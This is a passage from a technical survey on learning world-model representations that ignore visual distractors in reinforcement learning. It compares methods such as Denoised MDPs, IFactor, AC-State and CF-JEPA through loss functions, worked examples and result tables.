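E[ Σ_t ln q(o_t|z_t) + ln q(r_t|z_t) − β KL( p(z_t|z_t−1,a_t−1,o_t) ‖ m(z_t|z_t−1,a_t−1) ) ]

The first two terms favour codes from which the model can reconstruct the image and the reward. The third penalises whatever the transition model failed to predict, much as RPC does.

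The policy then learns from codes instead of images. Starting from the code of a real observation, the transition model generates a sequence of future codes under the policy's own actions. The reward model scores each step, and a value model estimates the return beyond the end of the sequence. The agent adjusts its policy to increase the total. The decoder affects this stage only through the information it caused the code to retain.

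A rough calculation shows why the code keeps the background. Suppose the image has 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, and the decoder models its errors as normally distributed with variance 1. Each number then adds half its squared error to the loss, in nats. If the television fills 30% of the image, and a code that omits the current frame leaves an average squared error of 0.05 there, the omission adds ½ × 3,686 × 0.05 ≈ 92 nats to the loss at every step. Recording which of 1,000 frames is showing adds about 6.9 nats (with β = 1), and much less if the frames follow a predictable order.

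If the robot fills 1% of the image, the same average error there adds only about 3 nats to the loss. The reward is a single number among more than 12,000. A model too small to represent both the robot and the television can therefore reduce its loss more by representing the television.

Fu and colleagues looked for this effect by training Dreamer at half, one and two times its original number of parameters on Cheetah Run, in which a simulated animal learns to run. On a plain background, size made little difference. With a video playing behind the animal, returns were much lower and rose with each increase in size. Fu and colleagues conclude that the background was using up the model's capacity. The experiment measured returns, not what the codes contained, but the plain-background results indicate that even the smallest model had enough capacity for the running itself.

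Removing the decoder and relying on the reward can discard information the agent needs. In an example from the same paper, the position of a humanoid robot's centre of mass is enough to predict the reward for moving forward, but the agent may need the pose of the whole body to choose its next action. Adding the reconstruction and reward objectives together doesn't solve the problem either, since Dreamer already does that.

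### Two branches that share one image

Fu and colleagues' method, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), trains two world models. The task model learns to predict the reward. The distractor model is trained against an adversary so that its code carries no information about the reward. The adversary is a separate network that learns to predict the reward from the distractor code, while the distractor model learns to make that prediction fail. The two models reconstruct the image together, and the policy uses only the task model's code.

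The distractor model is also trained to reconstruct the image by itself. Without this loss term, the task model could describe the whole scene while the distractor model encoded nothing.

TIA assumes that the two parts of the state evolve independently, although both may respond to actions. It also combines the two reconstructions with a mask that sets, for each pixel, how much comes from each branch. This design suits a robot with a video playing behind it, but not a shaking camera, which moves the robot and the background together, so that no mask can assign the shaking to one branch.

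Independence from the reward is also a weaker condition than irrelevance. Suppose a robot arm and a ball are each on the left or the right, independently and with equal probability, and the reward is 1 when they are on the same side. Neither position alone gives any information about the reward, but together they determine it. The adversarial loss therefore doesn't penalize the distractor branch for modeling the arm. The task branch still needs the arm's position, but it may have to learn it from the reward alone, because the distractor branch already reconstructs the arm in the image. A later study found that TIA failed on a task of this kind, where an arm has to reach a randomly placed ball.

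### The groups in a Denoised MDP

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts information by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward. In its example, a person opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The curtain is controllable and affects the amount of light. A bird on the windowsill, which flies off when the curtain moves, is controllable but irrelevant. The weather affects the light but the person can't control it, and a distant plane is neither controllable nor relevant. Only the curtain matters for the decision, because opening it is the best action in any weather.

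A Denoised MDP divides the latent state into up to three groups, here called x, y and w:

- x follows p(x'|x,a) and contributes a reward r_x
- y follows p(y'|y) and contributes a reward r_y
- w follows p(w'|x',y',w,a) and contributes no reward

The total reward is r_x + r_y, and the image depends on all three groups. The curtain belongs in x, the weather and the plane in y, and the bird in w. The policy takes only x as input and learns only from r_x. Like the sunshine bonus, r_y changes the return but not the best policy.

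Fitting this structure to data isn't enough to remove noise, because many divisions fit equally well. In particular, x may contain the entire state while the other groups stay empty. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the fit in which x contains the least information about the observations, given the actions. As in RPC, the divergence between what the encoder reports and what the model predicted gives an upper bound on this information. The training loss becomes

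L_recon + α [ KL_x + β ( KL_y + KL_w ) ]

where L_recon measures errors in the reconstructed images and rewards, and each KL term sums the prediction errors for one group over time. The weight β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 1 there is no preference between the groups, and at lower values a nat of information costs less in y or w than in x.

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, a television that shows one of 1,000 random frames adds 6.9 nats per step to the loss if it is encoded in x but only 1.7 in y, so putting it in y gives the lower loss. If the robot moves at random in one of four directions, its next position adds nothing to the loss in x, where the model is given the action and can predict the position exactly. In y, where the model isn't given the action, the position adds 0.25 × ln 4 ≈ 0.35 nats per step, so putting it in x gives the lower loss.

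This sorting depends on varied actions. If the data came from a policy that always took the same action from a given position, y could predict the next position as well as x could, with a smaller penalty. Predictable films are also a problem, as they were for RPC, because moving one from x to y reduces the penalty very little.

### Results with four kinds of noise

Wang and colleagues used only x and y in their main experiments, because the version with w took longer to train and sometimes performed worse. In those experiments, x therefore keeps everything the agent can control, including irrelevant things like the bird.

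They tested three simulated control tasks (running, walking and reaching for a ball) under four conditions: no distractors, natural videos in the background, those videos plus a noisy sensor, and those videos plus a camera that drifted at random. The noisy sensor let the brightness of a patch of background affect the reward. The table gives average returns over the three tasks, from five runs each. CURL, in the last column, learns without a world model and trains on randomly cropped images.

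| Condition | Denoised MDP | Dreamer | TIA | CURL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 801 | 849 | 770 | 417 |
| Video background | 598 | 228 | 407 | 478 |
| Video and noisy sensor | 563 | 212 | 261 | 354 |
| Video and moving camera | 254 | 99 | 152 | 390 |

Adding the video reduced Dreamer's return by 73% and the Denoised MDP's by 25%. TIA fell between them with the video alone, but lost much of its advantage over Dreamer when the background also affected the reward. TIA's distractor branch is not allowed to contain anything that predicts the reward, so background brightness has to go into the task branch. A Denoised MDP can put it in y, which has its own reward term.

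Every method struggled with the moving camera. CURL did best there, and Wang and colleagues suggest that its random cropping effectively built in prior knowledge of this kind of noise. An agent trained on the true state scored about 910 in each of these conditions, so even the best results with distractors were well below what is possible.

The advantage also depends on how the policy is trained. The returns above come from policies trained by backpropagating through the world model, as in Dreamer. With soft actor-critic on the same codes, the Denoised MDP scored 310 with a video background and TIA scored 318. All these agents saw distractors throughout training, so the results are mainly evidence about learning in the presence of noise, and weaker evidence about how a trained agent handles an unfamiliar kind of background.

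A further test used RoboDesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk, with a television in view. Pressing a green button tints the television's picture green, and the reward depends on how green the picture is. A model that ignored the television would therefore fail, because the tint matters even though the programme is irrelevant. In reconstructions from the trained Denoised MDP, the arm, the button and the tint change in x, while the programme, the lighting and the camera's movement change in y. TIA did not separate any of these factors. Policies from the Denoised MDP generally received more reward than those from the other methods.

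*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), which proposes a competing method, credits Denoised MDPs with separating relevant from irrelevant components but reports higher variance and only moderate performance amid distractions. Returns also varied in the original results, where Denoised MDPs scored 598 with a standard deviation of 118 on video backgrounds, although TIA's standard deviation was higher, at 225.

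### What must hold for x to be sufficient

The guarantee that the policy can ignore y requires that y not influence x and that y's effect on the reward be a separate additive term. The weather in the curtain example meets both conditions, but a traffic light does not meet the second.

The driver in the earlier traffic-light example earns 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. If this reward were a sum of one term for the car and one for the light, the two correct combinations of car and light would have the same total reward as the two wrong ones. But the totals are 2 and 0, so no exact fit can put the light in y. The light has to go into x, which is possible because the form p(x'|x,a) also allows variables that don't respond to the action. So x must sometimes contain variables that the agent can't control, although the paper's summary describes useful information as both controllable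 and relevant to the reward.

Wang and colleagues argue that the structure guarantees that x holds everything useful. This is true of an exact fit, but an inexact fit can have a lower training loss. Suppose α = 1, the light shows a new random colour at every step, and the driver acts at random. Recording the colour adds 0.69 nats to the loss if it is in x and 0.69β nats if it is in y. If the colour is in y, the best prediction the two reward terms can make is ½ every time. With an assumed variance of 1 for the reward, this adds ½ × 0.25 = 0.125 nats. Moving the light into y therefore lowers the total loss when 0.69(1 − β) is more than 0.125, or when β is below about 0.82.

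A policy that reads x would then be right only half the time. This mistake would be less likely if the light changed less often or the loss weighted reward errors more heavily. But the setting that removes noise from x can also remove a variable the policy needs. The image reconstruction won't reveal this, because the colour is still in the model, outside x.

Wang and colleagues point out that shared causes are another difficulty. When a drone flies in front of a tree, the wind pushes the drone, so the wind must be in x. The wind also moves the leaves, and because y has to evolve independently of everything else, the leaves must go into x too, although the drone doesn't need them.

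### Selecting latent variables by their path to the reward

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints*, ignore controllability when choosing the policy's inputs. They select latent variables by tracing relevance back from the reward, much as Dearden and Boutilier, and later Ma and colleagues, did with known variables. The resulting set, which they call the action-sufficient representation, includes the traffic light even though the agent can't control it. Their model has to discover the variables in images, and it learns the graph at the same time, as a set of switches for the possible links between variables, actions, observations and rewards.

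Huang and colleagues prove that the selected set is a minimal subset sufficient for learning the policy. They also show that a variable belongs to it exactly when it carries information about the future return, given the last two actions and the previous values of the selected variables. The proof assumes that the graph is Markov, meaning that variables it separates are independent in the data, and faithful, meaning that the data contain no other independences.

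The second assumption excludes some simple tasks. Suppose two lamps each turn on or off at random at every step, and the correct button depends on whether they match. Even if we know which button the agent pressed, neither lamp alone helps predict the reward. The test would therefore leave out both lamps, although the agent needs to see both.

The training objective includes a reward when the selected variables predict the return and a penalty when the other variables do. It also includes an information penalty like the one in Denoised MDPs and a penalty on the number of selected variables. Huang and colleagues report that policies using this representation have a clear advantage in a car-racing simulation and in VizDoom, a platform based on a first-person shooter game.

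### What identifiability adds

A model can fit the data perfectly even if its learned groups don't correspond to real parts of the environment, so the correspondence we have assumed so far is not guaranteed. Suppose the robot's position and the television's brightness are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are then also independent and standard normal. A model that uses these two codes can fit the images exactly as well as one that uses the original variables, but each code mixes position and brightness equally, so a policy that uses either code depends on the background.

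A model is identifiable if unlimited data would rule out such mixtures. Huang and colleagues prove a limited form of identifiability for linear environments with Gaussian noise, where the data determine the model up to a rotation or reflection of some of its coefficients.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, extend this to nonlinear environments with a method called IFactor. They divide the latent state into four blocks, according to whether the agent can control the variables and whether they are relevant to reward. They prove that each block is identifiable as a whole, meaning that the learned block has a one-to-one relation to the true one. Variables may still mix within a block, but this is harmless if the policy takes the whole block as input.

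The theorem needs two main assumptions. First, the latent variables, which include an extra term for anything else that affects the return, must map smoothly and invertibly to the image and the future return. An image in which furniture hides the robot can violate this. Second, the way the image and the return respond to small changes in the latent variables must vary enough from state to state. A linear map fails because its response is the same everywhere. The causal model also allows the variables to influence each other only from one step to the next. Liu and colleagues name this as the main limitation, since a camera with a slow frame rate would make some effects look simultaneous.

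They tested the theorem on synthetic data that meet its conditions, by trying to predict each true block from each learned one. R², the share of the variation that a prediction explains, was between 0.97 and 1.00 for matching blocks and at most 0.25 for mismatched blocks in either direction. A Denoised MDP recovered the blocks less accurately on the same data.

### The dispute over uncontrollable variables

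IFactor gives its policy both reward-relevant blocks, including the one the agent doesn't control. Liu and colleagues present this as a correction to Denoised MDPs, which they describe as using only controllable, relevant variables. Their example is a driver who has to respond to other cars and the weather.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "controllable". In IFactor, a variable is controllable if the last action affects it directly, within one step. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a cart that has to balance a pole, with a green light and a second, independent cart-pole as distractors. IFactor classified the cart's position as controllable and the pole's angle as uncontrollable, because a push moves the cart at once but tilts the pole only on the following step. A policy that ignored the uncontrollable variables would therefore fail to balance the pole.

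A Denoised MDP trained on the same data should not make that mistake, because the pole responds to the cart and so has to stay in x. Other drivers who react to the agent's car also have to stay in x. The criticism is stronger for variables like the traffic light, which evolve independently and which the training loss can push into y.

Liu and colleagues also checked which blocks a policy needs in RoboDesk. They trained soft actor-critic on different combinations, and the two reward-relevant blocks together gave the best returns. Policies that read only the controllable one of these, or all four blocks, did worse. With its standard training, IFactor performed about as well as a Denoised MDP on this task. They report that IFactor did better on the control tasks with videos, noisy sensors and moving cameras. That comparison used three runs per task and took most of the other methods' scores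 from Wang and colleagues' paper.

The RoboDesk model classed the green tint of the television as irrelevant, although the tint determines the reward. Liu and colleagues explain that pressing the button turns the screen green, so the tint adds no information about the reward once the model represents the arm and the button. This is the problem of duplicate variables that Jong and Stone noticed. Ignoring the tint is harmless as long as the button works, but if someone disconnected the button, a policy that uses the button and not the screen could not detect the failure.

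### Keeping information for tasks that come later

All of these methods use a single reward to decide what is relevant, so they can discard information that a later task needs. For example, the robot may later have to leave the room when the film ends. If the film has 100 frames and is at a random point when the robot starts, a robot whose representation contains only its position will pick the right moment 1% of the time, while one whose representation includes the current frame can be right every time.

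Training a new policy on the old representation won't help, because no later computation can restore what the encoder has removed. Keeping everything in case a later task needs it avoids this loss, but every irrelevant bit gives the agent more to learn, as in the example with eight backgrounds.

Models that sort information into groups partly avoid this choice. In Denoised MDPs and IFactor, the groups jointly reconstruct the whole image, so the model keeps much more information than the policy uses. The frame of the film is still in y, and a designer could give a new policy access to it without training a new encoder from scratch. RPC and RePo don't allow this because they are designed to remove the frame entirely.

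Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned their encoder to estimate the joint positions of the RoboDesk arm from images, and it was more accurate than the alternatives across a wide range of training set sizes. This result shows that separating out the noise can make the remaining information easier to use. Because joint positions were already relevant to the original task, it doesn't show how well the groups work for a task that needs information from y.

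### CausalDreamer: sorting the latents of an existing model

The models described so far learn their groups from scratch, one task at a time. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas et al., 2026) adds the groups to a large world model after its training. The base model has 350 million parameters, follows the design of Dreamer 4 and learned from recordings of 200 tasks. Its tokenizer turns each video frame into 4,096 numbers, and its dynamics model predicts those numbers for later frames. The tokenizer learned only to reconstruct frames, without rewards or actions.

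CausalDreamer leaves the tokenizer unchanged and re-encodes its output into four groups of 1,024 numbers. Two networks take the action as an input and output the controllable groups. Another network predicts the reward from the two reward-relevant groups. A decoder must recover the tokenizer's original output from all four groups. The new representation is as large as the old one, so the method reorganises information instead of compressing it. CausalDreamer then fine-tunes the dynamics model to predict the new groups.

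To choose actions, the model simulates many candidate action sequences and picks those with the highest predicted reward. Jha and colleagues scaled returns so that random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. On ten tasks from the training data, the model averaged 0.199, versus 0.175 for the base model. A version given the same extra training without the groups reached 0.167, so training time alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

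Six further tasks changed one feature of a familiar task.

| What changed | Base model, before and after the change | CausalDreamer, before and after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Background (catching a ball in a cup) | 0.120, then 0.088 | 0.172, then 0.175 |
| Background (turning an object with a finger) | 0.067, then 0.087 | 0.237, then 0.316 |
| Object (a banana instead of a cube) | 0.019, then 0.005 | 0.072, then 0.222 |
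| Maze layout, first maze | 0.447, then 0.260 | 0.494, then 0.240 |
| Maze layout, second maze | 0.524, then 0.388 | 0.398, then 0.363 |
| Maze layout, third maze | 0.568, then 0.647 | 0.569, then 0.527 |

CausalDreamer averaged 0.307 on the changed tasks, and the base model averaged 0.246. CausalDreamer did better with new backgrounds and the new object, but worse in all three new mazes. However, the new backgrounds hardly affected the base model, whose average on those two tasks went from 0.094 to 0.088, and CausalDreamer already had most of its lead on the original backgrounds. The scores are therefore evidence that it plans better on these tasks, but only weak evidence that the groups protect it from a distractor shift. The researchers did not test the extra-training version on the changed tasks, and they ran no significance tests.

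Jha and colleagues tested the representation more directly by rendering the same simulated states with two different backgrounds and measuring which numbers changed. Between 74% and 79% of the change was in the reward-irrelevant groups, compared with about 45% in the corresponding half of the tokenizer's output. The groups therefore separate out the background only partly, since about a quarter of the change is still in numbers that should not depend on the background.

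Even a perfect separation might not have protected the planner, because the reward predictor it uses, which is part of the dynamics model, reads all four groups. Jha and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest restricting the predictor to the relevant groups. They also note that nothing in the training stops reward information from entering the irrelevant groups, and that they didn't test whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions.

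In four entirely new environments, CausalDreamer scored −0.055 and the base model 0.028, both close to random play. Keeping everything was not enough for transfer, at least with these models.

### TC-WM: compressing without a reward

*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces TC-WM, a method that compresses the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. These features describe textures, lighting and backgrounds as well as objects. TC-WM uses a linear projection to map them to a much smaller code and learns to predict how that code changes.

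The training data contains no reward, so TC-WM uses proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper, to indicate what matters. One part of the code must match these readings, and the model must also predict their next values. A linear decoder has to reconstruct the original DINOv2 features from the whole code.

The paper calls a code task-centric if it preserves the current proprioceptive readings and is as good as the full history for predicting future ones. This definition doesn't require the code to keep an object that never affects the robot's body. In the catcher game, a code could meet the definition while recording the paddle and losing the fruit. In TC-WM, only the reconstruction of the image features trains the encoder to keep such an object, and it trains the encoder to keep the wallpaper in the same way.

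The paper includes a theorem like IFactor's, except that the part of the representation aligned with proprioception matches the true physical variables up to a linear map and a shift. The theorem assumes, among other things, that training has aligned that part with proprioception well enough, so it describes what successful training would achieve.

The evaluation covered nine environments. TC-WM was the only method to beat DINO-WM on all three manipulation tasks (lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut). DINO-WM predicts DINOv2 features without compressing them. On easier navigation tasks, TC-WM roughly matched the best alternative. A random projection to a small code did poorly, so what the code kept mattered more than its size.

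TC-WM also predicted its own future codes with the lowest error on nearly all tasks, but this is weak evidence of quality, because a code that contains less is easier to predict. In the paper's ablation, removing the reconstruction of the DINOv2 features made the code collapse and become trivially easy to predict, while success at lifting the cube fell sharply. Removing the proprioceptive training also reduced success but left the reconstructed images almost as accurate as before.

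The robustness test added random noise to the camera images or altered their colours. With noise in the lifting task, a measure of similarity between predicted and real images fell by 2.5% for TC-WM and by 4.8% for DINO-WM. The noise and colour changes affected the whole image rather than just the background, and the test did not measure success at the task.

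## Recovering actions: encoders that keep what the agent can influence

A world model that puts a film in a separate group still has to model the film. An encoder needs neither a model of the film nor a reward if it learns only to infer the agent's action from the camera images before and after it. This is the inverse objective from the catcher game, and it can lose relevant variables that the agent doesn't control, like the falling fruit.

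### Exogenous block MDPs

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, formalise the problem as an exogenous block MDP. Their example is an agent walking past a pond, whose camera also captures ducks, ripples and changing sunlight. The state has an endogenous part x, such as the agent's position, and an exogenous part e, such as the ducks. Then:

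- the endogenous part moves with probability p(x'|x,a)
- the exogenous part moves with probability p(e'|e), whatever the agent does
- the observation o depends on x and e, and no observation can come from two different pairs (x,e)

The last condition, the block assumption, is that a single image is enough to identify both parts, which rules out cases where the robot is hidden behind furniture. The endogenous part has a finite and usually small number of values, while the exogenous part can have any number, and its values may be correlated over time, as a duck's position is.

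This is close to the factored MDP with the television, except that the split is based on what the agent can influence rather than what is relevant to reward. The car radio now belongs in x because the driver can change it. If the reward depends only on x, an optimal policy needs only x.

Bayes' rule shows why action prediction filters out e. If the policy π that collects the data looks only at x, the probability of an action given the observations on either side of it is

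p(a|o,o') = π(a|x) p(x'|x,a) p(e'|e) / Σ_b π(b|x) p(x'|x,b) p(e'|e)

The factor p(e'|e) is the same for every action, so it cancels. The best guess about the action therefore depends only on x and x', and so an encoder that drops e predicts actions as well as one that keeps the whole image.

The cancellation fails if the policy depends on e. Suppose a person steers the robot and stops it to watch whenever football comes on. The channel then helps to predict the action, so training encourages the encoder to keep it. Choosing actions at random avoids this problem.

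### Why adjacent observations are not enough

Dropping the noise is only half the task, since the encoder must also keep all of x. Consider a robot in a corridor of six cells, with a dock in the last one. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it runs into an end wall. An encoder could label the cells like this:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (dock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A | B | C | A | B | C |

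Moving right advances the letter (A to B, B to C, C to A), and moving left reverses it. The letter stays the same only when the robot pushes against a wall, which is at A for the left wall and C for the right. Two successive letters are therefore always enough to identify the action. The encoder scores perfectly with three codes for six cells, but reading C doesn't show whether the robot has reached the dock.

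Predicting the first action of a longer path exposes the mistake. If the robot starts in cell 2 and goes left twice, the wall stops it in cell 1. If it goes right twice, it reaches cell 4. Both cells have code A, so the first action can be predicted from the cell numbers but not from the letters. The same test from cell 5 separates cells 3 and 6, and three-step paths from cell 2 separate cells 2 and 5.

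### Learning which path led to an observation

Efroni and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee, called predictive path elimination (PPE). PPE keeps a list of action sequences, one for each endogenous state the agent can currently reach. At each time step, it extends every sequence by every possible action and runs the extended sequences in random order. It then trains a classifier to predict, from the final observation alone, which sequence the agent followed. If the classifier can't distinguish two sequences, they lead to the same endogenous state, and PPE deletes one.

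In the corridor, a robot that starts in cell 3 can make four sequences of two moves. Left-left ends in cell 1 and right-right ends in cell 5. Left-right and right-left both end in cell 3, so the best classifier gives each a probability of one half, regardless of what the television shows.

With S endogenous states, A actions and episodes of H steps, PPE explores the environment with high probability using a number of samples proportional to

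(SA)² H log( |F| / δ )

where |F| is the number of classifiers it chooses among and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The number of television frames doesn't occur in this bound. With 100 positions and four actions, (SA)² is 160,000 whether the television shows ten frames or ten million.

PPE's guarantee requires the endogenous part to start in nearly the same state every episode and to move almost deterministically. The level of randomness can be at most 1/(4SH) for S states and H steps, which is 1 in 20,000 for 100 states and 50 steps. PPE needs this regularity because it runs fixed action sequences without reacting to what it observes. It makes no assumptions about how the exogenous part starts or moves. It also doesn't assume that the data already cover every state, because its purpose is to find action sequences that reach them all.

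### AC-State and the smallest encoder that predicts actions

Few real robots can return to the same starting state thousands of times. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, drop this requirement with a method called AC-State, which can learn from a single long run. Its encoder φ minimises

E[ − log p( a_t | φ(o_t), φ(o_t+k), k ) ]

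where the number of steps k varies at random between 1 and a maximum K. The predictor receives the codes at both ends of the path and the path's length, and has to name the first action.

An encoder that copies the whole image also reaches the minimum loss. AC-State therefore selects the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among those with the lowest loss. The result is a minimal sufficient representation for predicting the agent's actions. In practice, Lamb and colleagues approximate this selection rule with an information bottleneck followed by vector quantisation, which replaces each code with the nearest entry in a finite list.

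They argue that the encoder this rule selects is exactly the endogenous state, under these conditions:

- the endogenous part has finitely many states and moves deterministically
- the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps, and K is at least D
- the data cover every endogenous state and action, and the policy that collected them ignores e

They acknowledge that the first condition excludes continuous control and makes scenes with many movable objects impractical. The second condition excludes irreversible events, such as a robot breaking.

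### A robot arm, nine mazes and a house

Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State on a real robot arm that moved between nine positions, surrounded by a television, flashing lights, drinking-bird toys and people walking past. They collected 14,000 samples over six hours. The learned states matched the nine positions perfectly. An encoder trained on adjacent images merged three distant positions in the middle row, the same kind of mistake as in the corridor. An autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the image, merged positions that looked alike. A decoder trained on AC-State's codes drew the arm in the right place and left the television blank.

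In the second test, the image showed nine mazes, each with its own agent, but the learner controlled only one agent. If each agent has c possible positions, there are c⁹ combinations. AC-State recovered the position of the controlled agent almost perfectly from 3,000 samples and ignored the other eight.

A harder version added actions that sent the agent back to the start. These made up a third of all actions, so an agent acting at random had a (2/3)²⁰ chance, or about 0.03%, of going 20 steps without a reset. With 25,000 samples, a random policy reached no more than 25% of the maze. When the agent used its learned states to explore, it covered the whole maze with the same number of samples. It counted its visits to each state, chose a rarely visited one as a goal and planned a route there. Only the first action of each trip was random, and AC-State learned to predict that action.

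The third test used 20,000 images from a simulated walk through a real house, with a camera that tilted up or down at random. AC-State did best at both recording the agent's location and discarding the tilt. The other methods recorded the location but also kept the tilt.

These tests measured what the codes contain and how well they support exploration. Lamb and colleagues leave open how useful the codes are for learning a rewarded task.

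### When longer paths do not help

The proof behind AC-State has a gap. Multi-step prediction can separate two states only if the agent can reach both from some third state in exactly the same number of steps. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) point out in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* that the proof assumes this number, which they call the witness distance, never exceeds D, but it can be larger or even infinite.

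Their first example amounts to a robot that chooses between two round trips from a hub. Going left starts one three-step trip, going right starts the other, and the robot's actions have no effect until it returns to the hub. The true endogenous state has five values, which are the hub and two stops on each trip. But knowing which trip the robot is on is enough to recover the choice it made at the hub. An encoder with three outputs (hub, left trip, right trip) therefore has the lowest possible loss, and AC-State selects it over the five-output encoder because it is smaller. This encoder gives the same output on a given trip whether the robot is one step from the hub or two.

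Increasing K doesn't help. The motion is periodic, so the robot can never be at the first and second stops after the same number of steps from the same place. The predictor receives the number of steps as input, so it never has to distinguish the stops.

Levine and colleagues repair this with an algorithm called ACDF, which adds a second term to the loss:

E[ − log g( φ(o_t+1) | φ(o_t), a_t ) ]

Here g predicts the next code from the current code and action. The three-output encoder gives both stops on the left trip the same code, and the robot is equally likely to be at either, so the next code is equally likely to be "left trip" or "hub". The resulting loss is 1 bit on two thirds of all steps, or about 0.67 bits per step. With all five states separate, the next code is certain and the loss is zero. A constant code would also make the loss zero, so the new term would not work without action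 prediction, which a constant code can't do.

The other failure occurs when K is too small. Suppose one trip from the hub takes two steps (one stop) and the other takes three (two stops). The longest of the shortest routes between places is then D = 3 steps. With K = 3, the encoder can merge the short trip's only stop with the long trip's last stop, because the robot can't reach both in the same number of steps from the same place until k = 4. The added term doesn't prevent this merger, since both stops lead straight back to the hub. If only one of them had the dock, the robot wouldn't know whether it had arrived.

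Levine and colleagues prove that K = 2D² + D is always enough to separate states with a finite witness distance. For D = 3 this gives K = 21, although K = 4 is enough in the example. They also construct cases in which K must grow with the square of D. With this longer horizon and the extra term, any encoder that minimises the ACDF loss keeps the full endogenous state, again provided that the data-collecting policy does not depend on the noise and covers every case.

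On the nine original mazes, AC-State and ACDF both ended training with an encoder good enough for planning in all 20 runs. In a similar environment with periodic motion, AC-State succeeded in 1 of 20 runs and ACDF in 19 of 20.

Levine and colleagues call the failures of AC-State "edge cases" in some sense. AC-State works with K = D if there is even one state in which the agent can stay put, as it can at the end walls of the corridor. The extra term still reduced the amount of data needed in their simulations without periodic motion.

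### Markov abstractions

A different repair keeps to adjacent observations and adds a contrastive term. Its aim is a Markov abstraction, a representation that itself has the Markov property, so that the current code and action fix the probabilities of the next code. For a policy that depends only on the code, Bayes' rule gives

p(o'|o,a) = p(a|o,o') p(o'|o) / π(a|z)

where z is the code of o. If the codes predict the action as well as the observations do, z and z' can replace o and o' in the first factor. For the second, write p(o'|o) as p(o') times the ratio p(o'|o) / p(o'), which measures how much likelier o' is after o than in general. If the codes determine this ratio too, then adding up over all observations with code z' leaves

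p(z'|o,a) = p(a|z,z') p(z'|z) / π(a|z)

The right-hand side depends on the current observation only through its code, which is the Markov property.

The contrastive term trains the encoder to preserve the ratio. A classifier receives pairs of codes, half from successive observations and half paired at random, and must distinguish the two kinds. The best possible classifier needs exactly this ratio. The term corrects the mistake in the corridor because cells 1 and 4 have different neighbours, and the mistake on the round trips because the first and second stops have different successors.

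Like the forward information objective, however, the contrastive term rewards the encoder for keeping a film, because the film's frames usually help distinguish successive observations from random pairs. Without the film, the abstraction would still be Markov, but it would not minimise this loss. Efroni and colleagues describe the same problem in an earlier contrastive method, which learns a separate state for every arrangement of the ducks. ACDF's extra term doesn't have this effect, because it trains the encoder to predict only what the code already contains.

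### CF-JEPA: planning in the controllable part

AC-State's guarantee covers finite, deterministic problems, whereas robots usually have continuous states and actions. Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, use action prediction in a world model for such settings. Like other JEPAs, the model predicts codes instead of images. Each code has 192 numbers, of which 128 form a controllable part and 64 an uncontrollable part. Training combines four losses:

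- **Forward prediction.** The controllable part and the action predict the next controllable part. The uncontrollable part predicts its own next value without the action.
- **Inverse prediction.** Two successive controllable parts must reveal the action between them.
- **An adversary.** A network tries to recover the action from two successive uncontrollable parts, and the encoder learns to make it fail.
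- **Spreading.** A regulariser pushes the codes towards a normal distribution, so that they can't all become the same.

To act, the agent encodes an image of the goal and simulates many action sequences. It chooses those predicted to bring the controllable part of the encoding closest to the controllable part of the goal. It does not use the uncontrollable part in planning.

Byrd and colleagues compare CF-JEPA with two related models. LeWM uses only the forward and spreading losses on an undivided code. SMWM, the model from *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), replaces the spreading loss with inverse prediction on the whole code. *Sensorimotor World Models* notes that AC-State's theory doesn't cover SMWM, which works with continuous states, predicts actions over a single step and doesn't limit the number of codes. All of this is also true of CF-JEPA.

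The distractors are coloured rectangles that slide along the edges of the image without covering the task. The table gives the share of trials that reached the goal.

| Task | Rectangles | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a thin arm to a target | none | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| | 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | none | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| | 2 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
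| | 64 | not tested | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Moving between two rooms | none | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| | 2 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| | 32 | not tested | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | none | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| | 2 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| | 128 | not tested | 0.73 | 0.70 |

With only two distractor rectangles, LeWM failed almost completely on two tasks. SMWM failed on the thin arm, and on other tasks only when there were many rectangles. CF-JEPA's performance dropped much less, although without distractors it was clearly worse than LeWM on the first two tasks.

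Byrd and colleagues' results for the thin arm show what went wrong. With two rectangles, the effective number of dimensions over which the codes varied fell from 48 to 2.2 for LeWM, from 3.7 to 1 for SMWM and from 42 to 13 for CF-JEPA. A decoder could still draw the arm from the controllable part of CF-JEPA's code, but not from LeWM's or SMWM's code.

CF-JEPA did better at pushing the block when it had trained with rectangles. The researchers suggest that the spreading loss forces both parts of the code to hold something, so in a scene where nothing is uncontrollable, some information about the block may end up in the part that the planner ignores. The model trained with rectangles also scored 0.87 in tests without them. This is one of the few tests here in which the distractors changed after training, though removing a distractor is an easier change than introducing an unfamiliar one. In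 the table, every model was tested with the same kind of rectangles it had trained with.

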